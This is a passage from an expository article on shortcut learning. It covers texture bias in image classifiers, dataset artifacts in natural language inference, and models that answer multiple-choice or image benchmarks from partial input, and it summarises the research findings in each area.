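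In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues also found high accuracy on familiar sources and poor accuracy on new ones. The consequences for patients were probably small. At least one of the criticised models reached several hospitals, but DeGrave told Imaging Technology News that clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors had laboratory tests.

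### Shortcuts without labels

These classifiers all learned from labels, so a correlation between the label and something else could explain their shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in models trained without labels. These models produce a numerical summary of each image, which other people use to build classifiers. A shortcut in the summaries can spread to every classifier that uses them.

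In one example, Kauffmann and colleagues built a COVID-19 detector using image summaries from PubMedCLIP, a medical model trained to match images with text. The images came from the same two kinds of source as the 2020 dataset. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 per cent. It classified every NIH image correctly, but in the smaller collection from publications and websites, it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the patients without COVID-19. The researchers traced which features made two images similar in PubMedCLIP's summaries. Pairs of COVID-19 images were often similar because of the writing on them. Writing is useful for matching an image with a text, but in the smaller collection it did not distinguish patients with COVID-19 from those without.

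Similarly, CLIP, the general-purpose model on which PubMedCLIP is based, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner. A classifier built on CLIP's summaries classified 85.0 per cent of the truck pictures correctly, and 80.5 per cent after the researchers added the logo to all of them. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck itself. In pictures of fish, however, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish.

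The sharpest failure came from a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which measures how far a picture differs, pixel by pixel, from pictures of flawless products. It missed 4 per cent of the defects. When the researchers shrank the pictures with a better algorithm, which smooths away fine-grained noise, it missed 26 per cent. The noise had been raising the detector's scores, so removing it made defective products look normal.

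Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the learning method rather than the data. The differences between CLIP and the other two models on the same truck pictures support this. But the data still matter, because a tendency to notice writing leads to errors only when someone builds a classifier on a collection in which the writing goes with the label. Kauffmann and colleagues also describe their findings as the first of their kind, although *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported widespread Clever Hans effects in unsupervised detectors of unusual images.

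### Answering without the image

Developers use benchmarks of multiple-choice questions about pictures to compare language models that accept images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six such benchmarks without the pictures. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of the accuracy they had with the pictures. They often described the missing picture in detail and reasoned from the description.

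Some of this accuracy is luck. On MedXpertQA-MM, which has 2,000 medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 65.5 per cent correctly with the pictures and 44 per cent, or two thirds as many, without them. Random guessing would score 20 per cent, which is almost a third of GPT-5.1's score with the pictures. Some of the accuracy also comes from medical knowledge, because many questions describe the patient's symptoms and history, which a doctor could also use to narrow down the answer.

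Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that could not process images and trained it on the text of a large set of chest X-ray questions. On held-out questions from the same set, it beat all the leading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. Luck and general knowledge cannot explain this result. The comparison favours the small model because it had trained on more than half a million questions of the same type. But that training also allowed it to learn regularities in how the questions and options were written, which would be of no use with an actual X-ray.

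*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identified some of these regularities. Across six medical benchmarks, a group of openly available models averaged 62.63 per cent with the complete question, 53.96 per cent without the picture and 29.71 per cent with only the answer options. One cue was length, because writers of exam questions sometimes make the correct option longer or more specific than the others, which guides for examiners have long warned against. Wang and colleagues used a language model to edit 306 such questions so that length no longer indicated the answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points, and the models picked the edited wrong options 9.47 points more often. The editing may also have made those options more plausible, though medical reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled edits to the answer options valid.

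Both groups then tried to remove the questions that models could answer without seeing the picture. On the 1,000 questions that Wang and colleagues kept, accuracy was 5.21 per cent without the picture and only 26.59 per cent with it. After Asadi and colleagues applied a similar filter to a set of microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's score with pictures fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent. Guessing among five options would give 20 per cent, so scores below that level suggest that the filters did more than remove shortcuts. Deleting every question that a model gets right without the picture also deletes its lucky guesses, and leaves a surplus of questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. The low scores therefore understate how well the models can see.

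Evidence from messier data supports a more favourable view of the strongest models. *MedRealMM* (2026) tested models on online consultations in China in which patients had sent pictures with their messages. Adding the pictures raised the scores of leading general-purpose models by 14 to 20 points, almost doubling some of them. Models specialised for medicine gained less than 6 points.

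## Is texture a shortcut or a real feature of objects?

The photographer's tag and the hospital markers were in the pictures because of how people collected the pictures. Texture is a harder case because elephants have wrinkled grey skin in the world as well as in the dataset, yet a classifier that relies on it can label a cat image with that texture as an elephant.

### A cat with elephant skin

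Many researchers believed that convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan a picture with small learned filters, recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. But CNNs could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on line drawings. Drawings look so unlike photographs, however, that the networks may have failed on them for other reasons. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, therefore made pictures that look more like photographs but have the shape of one object and the texture of another.

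They used style transfer, in which a program uses a neural network to measure the features in a picture. From a photograph of a cat, the program records which features occur where. From a photograph of elephant skin, it records only which features tend to occur together, regardless of position. It then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it matches both records. The result has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71 per cent for the original cat photograph and "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent for the combined picture.

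Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories and showed them to ten people and four CNNs. All four networks had classified the original objects and textures correctly. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent. The networks ranged from 17.2 per cent for VGG-16 to 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1 per cent. The formula counts only answers that match the shape or the texture, which leaves out many answers. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested their own ResNet-50. Its answers matched the shape for 11.7 per cent of the pictures and the texture for 48.4 per cent, so its shape bias was 11.7/60.1,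 or 19.5 per cent. About 40 per cent of its answers matched neither.

To test whether a CNN could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, which renders each ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture is almost useless for predicting the label. A ResNet-50 trained first on ordinary ImageNet and then on these pictures had a shape bias of 81 per cent. It was also more accurate than the standard network under most kinds of distortion, with the exception of blur, although it had not trained on any of them. Because the network's design had not changed, Geirhos and colleagues attributed the texture bias to ImageNet and suggested that standard networks take a "shortcut".

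### Small patches and random crops

Such a shortcut is possible only if small details are enough to identify most ImageNet pictures, and *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) showed that they are. The paper's BagNets score each small patch of a picture separately for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, then average the scores. The arrangement of the patches doesn't matter, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a picture of a bicycle. With 33-pixel-wide patches of 224-pixel-wide pictures, the correct category was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6 per cent of the pictures. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5 per cent, about the same as for AlexNet.

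The same method fails on Stylized-ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues found that the accuracy of a BagNet with 9-pixel patches fell from 70.0 per cent on ordinary ImageNet to 10.0 per cent when they trained and tested it on the stylised pictures. Local details predict ImageNet's labels very well, but only while the pictures keep their natural textures.

The network's design could still make texture easier to learn. Hermann and colleagues tested this with large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so that shape and texture differed only in size. CNNs learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The researchers then looked for causes in how people train networks on ImageNet. One was random cropping, a standard technique that shows the network a different piece of each picture every time, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. A piece that small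 often contains an animal's fur but not its outline. Other changes to the training pictures had the opposite effect:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
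| Stronger changes and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Each row includes the changes in the rows above it. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell as shape bias rose, but accuracy on a separate set of sketches rose from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent.

Standard networks also contained information about shape that they did not use. When Hermann and colleagues trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's internal activity, it identified the shape in 77.9 per cent of the conflict pictures and the texture in 65.6 per cent. AlexNet's later layers lost some of the shape information.

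### Larger models and a misleading ratio

Newer models have a higher shape bias. Many are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can combine information from distant ones at every step. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reports a shape bias of 87 per cent for its largest model. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested language models that accept images. Their shape bias on multiple-choice questions ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 per cent. Most scored higher than CLIP, the model that many of them use to process images, which scored roughly 60 per cent. Rewording the question alone moved the figure as low as 49 per cent and as high as 72 per cent, with little effect on accuracy. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also reports a shift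 from texture to shape in image classifiers trained with guidance from language.

But a higher ratio does not always mean better use of shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures has the same shape bias as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. In practice, the vision transformer in *FlexiViT* (2022), which can use patches of different sizes, had a higher shape bias with larger patches, mainly because it recognised fewer textures.

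Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, tested directly whether models use overall shape. They generated sets of sixteen square tiles that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. A model scores only if it recognises both animals, which it cannot do from texture alone because the tiles are the same. Training on stylised pictures greatly increased shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Of two transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy, about 75 and 76 per cent, the one trained on pictures paired with text scored 77.8 per cent on the anagrams, and the one trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6 per cent.

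### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the conflict pictures. Style transfer covers both the object and the background with the new texture, which gives a network more texture than shape to respond to. The new texture often includes colours and pieces of outline. People in the 2018 experiment also answered by clicking on icons showing the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

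Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt overall shape they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the shape of parts such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter that preserves strong edges reduced texture, and conversion to grey removed colour. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures:

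| Cue weakened | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

Reducing texture did far less damage than disrupting local shape, so Burgert and colleagues concluded that CNNs rely mainly on local shape.

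Both experiments could be right about the same network, because one measures which cue the network follows when texture and shape conflict, and the other measures whether it can recognize ordinary objects without their texture. Suppose a network gives each category three points if the texture matches and two if the shape matches, while categories that match neither get at most one point. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" beats "cat" by three points to two. The network follows texture in every such conflict, so its shape bias is zero. On an ordinary elephant, removing the texture leaves two points for "elephant", which is still enough to win.

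The two studies also define "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, so a picture crowded with bottles is a "bottle texture" even though each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of a single bottle as shape, so some of what the 2018 study called texture is local shape in the 2025 study. Both studies found that older CNNs make little use of overall shape, since the basic ResNet-50 kept 83 per cent of its accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle.

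A larger loss of accuracy shows greater reliance on a cue only if the experimenters weakened both cues equally. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The shuffle also adds seams between its squares, which might lower the accuracy of even a network that did not use shape. The squares are about 37 pixels wide, so nearly every 33-pixel patch that a BagNet processes would cross a seam.

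Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to compare blurring and warping at levels that made the categories similarly hard to separate. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements that did not come from any of the networks under test, then calculated how far apart the categories were relative to the spread within each category. When blurring and warping had reduced this ratio by similar amounts, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that texture matters more. But blurring also weakens outlines, and they replaced the shuffle with a smoother kind of warping, so the matching alone may not explain the reversal. Whether CNNs rely more on shape or texture in ordinary photographs is still unsettled.

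### Elephant skin and the photographer's tag

An editing test can show that a cue affects a classifier's output, but not why the cue goes with the label, so it cannot distinguish texture from a tag. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made one classifier label it "horse", and giving a cat elephant skin made ResNet-50 label it "elephant". The tag went with horses because one supplier had contributed many of the horse pictures, whereas the skin is part of the elephant and will also appear in pictures from other photographers.

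This supports the view that texture is a real pattern that holds in fewer settings than shape does. It holds for elephants in zoos and on savannahs, but not for bronze elephants, drawings of elephants or elephants silhouetted at dusk.

Research on natural images helps to explain why local patterns hold so widely. Batterman and Woodward, in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, describe work from the 1990s by Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek, who photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. When they averaged the pixels in blocks up to 32 pixels wide, the distribution of contrast kept the same form. Other researchers had found similar scaling in pictures of quite different places. Ruderman explained it by considering pairs of pixels a distance x apart. If P(x) is the probability that both belong to the same object, their average squared difference in brightness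 is

D(x) = P(x) × D_same(x) + (1 − P(x)) × D_different(x)

D_same is usually smaller than D_different because two points on one object tend to share a material and similar lighting. The resulting correlations come from the way objects fill a scene, so they do not depend on who took the pictures. Batterman and Woodward argue that such structure in the data helps explain why networks succeed on new images. But Ruderman's result is about objects in general and does not show that any particular texture is a reliable sign of an elephant.

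Some local cues in ImageNet are much more like the tag. Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera. A BagNet treats fingers and fish scales the same way, although only the scales belong to the fish. In other tasks, texture is close to being the core feature. Burgert and colleagues found that networks that classify aerial and satellite pictures relied more on texture than networks for everyday photographs did, perhaps because fields and residential areas have no typical outline. Even in ImageNet, zebras, maize and stone walls were among the categories that depended unusually little on local shape.

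Texture can also count as a shortcut when judged against the human category. People use "elephant" for a kind of animal, and a cat with strange skin would still be a cat. A standard ResNet-50 includes the correct label in its top five guesses for 92.9 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 16.4 per cent of stylised ones. This drop fits the definition of a shortcut, but stylising changes the texture and keeps the label, so texture had to fail. A test that kept texture and scrambled outlines would make shape look like the shortcut. The failure on sketches is better evidence, because people do draw elephants and expect others to recognise them.

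Texture may instead be a legitimate cue that ImageNet makes too important. ImageNet includes many dog breeds with similar outlines, and Hermann and colleagues note that a network may have to tell them apart by their coats. Its pictures are mostly well lit, and random crops remove outlines. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's shape bias fell after ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet, but not after fine-tuning on the same pictures with CLIP's original method of matching images to text. The importance of texture therefore depends on the training task as well as on the pictures.

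Unlike the tag in the horse example, texture can still shorten the code for labels outside the original collection. Suppose a texture rule is right for 90 per cent of the pictures in a collection and 75 per cent of those elsewhere. With the old probabilities, the rule saves only 56 bits on 1,000 new labels. Resetting the probabilities to match the new pictures raises the saving to 189 bits. The tag rule would still save nothing after such a reset.

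This last view best fits the experiments on everyday photographs. Networks keep information about shape that they do not use, and changes to training shift the balance between the cues. Discarding texture also lowers accuracy. After further training on stylised pictures, the top prediction of the ResNet-50 with the 81 per cent shape bias was correct for 60.2 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures, against 76.1 per cent for the standard network. Part of the gap may be because that later training lacked ordinary photographs. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones reached 76.7 per cent. Kim and colleagues likewise found that among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be better at recognising both shapes and textures.

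It is harder to say how much texture should count. The human figure of 95.9 per cent comes from pictures of things that do not exist, and ordinary photographs almost never show the shape of one animal with the skin of another. A network could therefore classify ordinary photographs perfectly regardless of whether it would follow shape or texture when the two conflict.

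## How can a model label sentence pairs after reading only one sentence?

In natural language inference (NLI), many of the regularities that models have learned come from the people who wrote the data. Each NLI item pairs a premise with a second sentence, the hypothesis, and the model must say whether the hypothesis is true given the premise (entailment), false (contradiction) or possibly either (neutral). Because the label describes how the two sentences relate, a system that sees only the hypothesis should usually do little better than guessing, but on two large and popular datasets such systems did much better.

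### Three sentences for each premise

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues made the first of these, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs, and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The premises were captions from an existing collection of photographs. About 2,500 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk read the captions, without the photographs, and wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. In the example from the instructions, a worker given "Two dogs are running through a field" could write "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch".

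Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) used much the same procedure to build MultiNLI, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. Its 433,000 pairs have premises from ten kinds of American English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone conversations. The training data and the "matched" test pairs come from five of these kinds, and the "mismatched" test pairs come from the other five.

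Writing three sentences for every premise is tedious, and workers found quick ways to do it. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI whose premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock":

| Label | What the worker wrote | Shortcut in the writing |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the details vaguer |
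| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

The same habits recur throughout the dataset. Generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment. Neutral hypotheses often contain a purpose, a cause or an extra adjective such as "tall" or "sad". "Nobody", "no" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction, the last because a sleeping person is not doing what the caption describes. "Cat" also suggests contradiction, probably because many of the captions are about dogs. Some habits may come from the instructions, whose example contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Length is also a clue. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are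 entailed.

Bowman and colleagues had checked their labels by having four more workers label each of about 57,000 pairs. In 98 per cent of cases, at least three of the five labels agreed. But they checked each pair separately, and each bamboo-stick sentence has the right label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the fault is in the mix of examples, which makes it a problem of biased sampling.

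### Classifiers that never see the premise

Gururangan and colleagues tested how well the hypotheses alone predict the labels by training fastText on them, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with InferSent, a neural network that reads the words in order. The table gives the percentage of labels each model got right. InferSent's MultiNLI figures are for the development set, because the test labels were not public.

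| Dataset | Most frequent label | fastText | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

These habits also make the labels compressible. With three equally common labels, each takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. Poliak and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the SNLI hypotheses containing "sleeping" were contradictions, so the labels for those hypotheses take at most 0.65 bits each on average. But the five words most typical of contradictions in SNLI each appear in at most 3.2 per cent of contradiction hypotheses, so a classifier has to combine many weak clues. Someone who has fastText's predictions needs to be told only which are wrong and, for those, which of the other two labels is right. That takes at most 1.24 bits per label, a saving of about 3,400 bits on 10,000 labels.

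Both classifiers did almost as well on the mismatched pairs as on the matched ones. The mismatched premises come from kinds of text that weren't in the training data, but workers wrote the hypotheses under nearly the same instructions, so the clues were still there.

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and on six of them InferSent did better than always guessing the most frequent label. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only two for which people had written hypotheses to fit a given label. This suggests that the writing task introduced clues to the label, but the comparison is weak because the four datasets without any gain were also the four smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer. InferSent may have had too few examples to find clues there.

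Not every clue is an artifact. In one dataset, generated from linguistic annotations, the task is to judge whether the participants in an event had certain properties. Without reading about the event, InferSent correctly labelled the claim that some experts were sentient as entailed and the claim that a campaign was sentient as not entailed. It got 86.6 per cent of this dataset right, compared with 80.6 per cent for the best published system that used both sentences. Experts are sentient outside the dataset too, so Poliak and colleagues distinguish such background knowledge from irregularities in the data. In another dataset the clue was bad grammar, because automatic word substitutions had produced many ungrammatical hypotheses, most of which were not entailed.

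Gururangan and colleagues then asked how far ordinary NLI models, which see both sentences, depend on these clues. They called a test pair "easy" if fastText had labelled it correctly from the hypothesis and "hard" if it had not, and tested three of the best models of the time:

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
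|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The drop of 20 points or more suggests that the clues helped. But the hard subset consists of pairs whose wording misled a classifier, like the medical questions left over after filtering, so scores on it probably understate how well the models would do on pairs without clues. A model that followed fastText's clues and ignored the premise would score close to zero on the hard subset, so scores of about 70 per cent on SNLI's hard pairs mean that the models were using the premise a good deal.

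Deleting the easy pairs would not solve the problem. If someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word's presence in a hypothesis would become a clue that the pair is neutral or entailed.

### Word overlap

A model can read both sentences and still use a shortcut. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. The hypothesis is the same in both cases, so a model can't infer the label from it alone. A model that predicts entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis will get the first pair right and the second wrong.

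McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested for this rule and two narrower versions of it. They also counted how many MultiNLI training pairs support and contradict each one:

| Predict entailment if the hypothesis is | A case where the rule fails | Supporting pairs | Contradicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
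| An unbroken string of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The first rule is right for 89 per cent of the pairs it covers. Workers' habits probably explain this as well, since deleting words from a premise is an easy way to write something it entails. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 per cent of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2 per cent of the others. MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs include only 261 exceptions to the rule, so getting them all wrong would lower a model's training accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Of those exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with another simple rule.

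McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, one of the best language models of the time, were almost always right on the first half. On the second half they mostly scored below 10 per cent, while guessing would score 50. BERT had scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI, but it always labelled pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" as entailment.

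HANS sentences are somewhat unnatural, and Mechanical Turk workers labelled only 76 per cent of the pairs correctly, although three linguists averaged 97 per cent. But the workers did about equally well on both halves of the dataset (75 and 77 per cent), so difficulty alone cannot explain why the models' errors are concentrated in one half.

The main cause seems to have been the training data. BERT does well on other tests that require it to tell subjects from objects, and when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, most of the models did very well on new pairs from the same templates. The added pairs helped less with kinds of sentence they didn't include. When the researchers left out passive sentences that entail the hypothesis but kept similar ones that don't, BERT got none of the omitted kind right. It had apparently learned another shortcut,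 that passives mean no entailment.

### When language models write the hypotheses

Developers now often use language models instead of crowd workers to write training data. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the original SNLI instructions and a third of the training premises. They checked 300 labels from each set by hand, then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone:

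| Writer | Labels the researchers agreed with | Hypothesis-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 92.7% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 96% |

GPT-4's labels were at least as accurate as the workers', but its hypotheses made the label much easier to guess without the premise. One reason is that it reused phrases. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions, and Mistral used "sitting on a bench" about as often. SNLI's hypotheses came from some 2,500 writers with different habits, while a single model wrote those in each new dataset. The models also copied words from the prompt, such as "There" and "couch".

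Many of the patterns in the models' hypotheses also appeared in people's. A classifier trained on hypotheses by SNLI workers correctly labelled 88 per cent of GPT-4's hypotheses but only 72 per cent of new ones by SNLI workers. GPT-4's training data may have included SNLI, but its hypotheses shared few words with the workers' for the same premise and label, so it was not just copying them. The models all date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak did not filter their output, though some developers would.

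### Answering from the options

Multiple-choice tests for language models have a similar weakness. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four openly available models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer letter. The best result was 58.5 per cent, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark where random guessing would score 25. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the models may have recognised the right answers by their style.

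Training on the options makes such clues easier to exploit. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question and tested it on held-out items:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
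| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

Three of these benchmarks were attempts to improve on earlier versions. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options. TruthfulQA's makers reduced its options to two after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often worked. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, selected partly because models did worse on it without the questions. All three still had strong clues, but other models don't necessarily use the clues that a specially trained classifier can find. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got only 23 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

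A high score from the options alone might also reflect good reasoning, since a well-informed reader can sometimes work out the question from the four options. Balepur and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having Llama 2 first write a question for the options and then answer it. They examined 43 cases in which it had written an answerable question and picked the right option. Its question meant the same as the original in 42 per cent of them, so more than half of these successes need another explanation. Memorisation probably doesn't explain them, because the models did no better than the baseline when the researchers left the options blank or made them identical.

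Newer models explain their reasoning before answering. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models, and all of them scored above chance when shown only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7 per cent this way on ARC, a set of school science questions. Letting the models reason first improved their options-only scores in only 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers read 180 of the explanations. Some relied on superficial clues, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83 per cent of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9 per cent when it chose a wrong one.

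That contrast does not show that the guess led to the answer. A model that already favours the right option because of a superficial clue will also find it easier to guess the question. The models' explanations passed several checks, but they may still not reflect how the models chose. In one check, researchers altered an option, and the models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

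In one multiple-choice item, the options contained a clue to the answer. The question asked what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model chose the glass bottle.

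### Using the whole input

A model that can answer from part of the input may still use all of it when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a student who learns from examples full of giveaways. The student will use the giveaways if the teacher hides the rest, but may still learn to do the task properly from complete examples.

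Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models use the premise by rewriting it so that the correct label changed. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. They rewrote the premise so that she was riding the ox in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. They edited 300 SNLI pairs in this way, choosing pairs that a simple word-based classifier or a hypothesis-only one had labelled correctly. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had been trained on both sentences of ordinary SNLI pairs, labelled about 73 per cent of the edited pairs correctly. The word-based classifier, which also saw both sentences, labelled 16 per cent correctly.

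RoBERTa was therefore using the premise. But its accuracy fell from 91 per cent on ordinary SNLI pairs to 42 per cent when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, so the old clues may still have affected its answers. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and datasets and found that models given the full input sometimes do rely on clues in one part of it, depending on the task and the data. Such edits also cannot prove that a model works out what the premise implies, because the HANS results showed that models following word overlap read the premise without doing so.

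*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) pairs multiple-choice questions that share two options but have different answers. For example, the answer to one question might be "the sun" and the answer to the other "the rain". A model that ignores the questions can get at most half of these right. Twelve models ranked almost the same on the 820 paired questions as on the original ones, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 in two versions of the test. This is good evidence that no model's rank came from using the options alone. It is weaker evidence about the scores, because clues that helped every model by a similar amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

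Chandak and colleagues found evidence that answer options inflate scores. They gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems with and without options. Its results with options were a poor guide to its results without them, with an agreement of 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In 85 per cent of the mismatches, the model was right only when it had options. Some of those correct answers would be lucky guesses, and others may have come from checking each option against the problem, which is sensible but easier than solving it.

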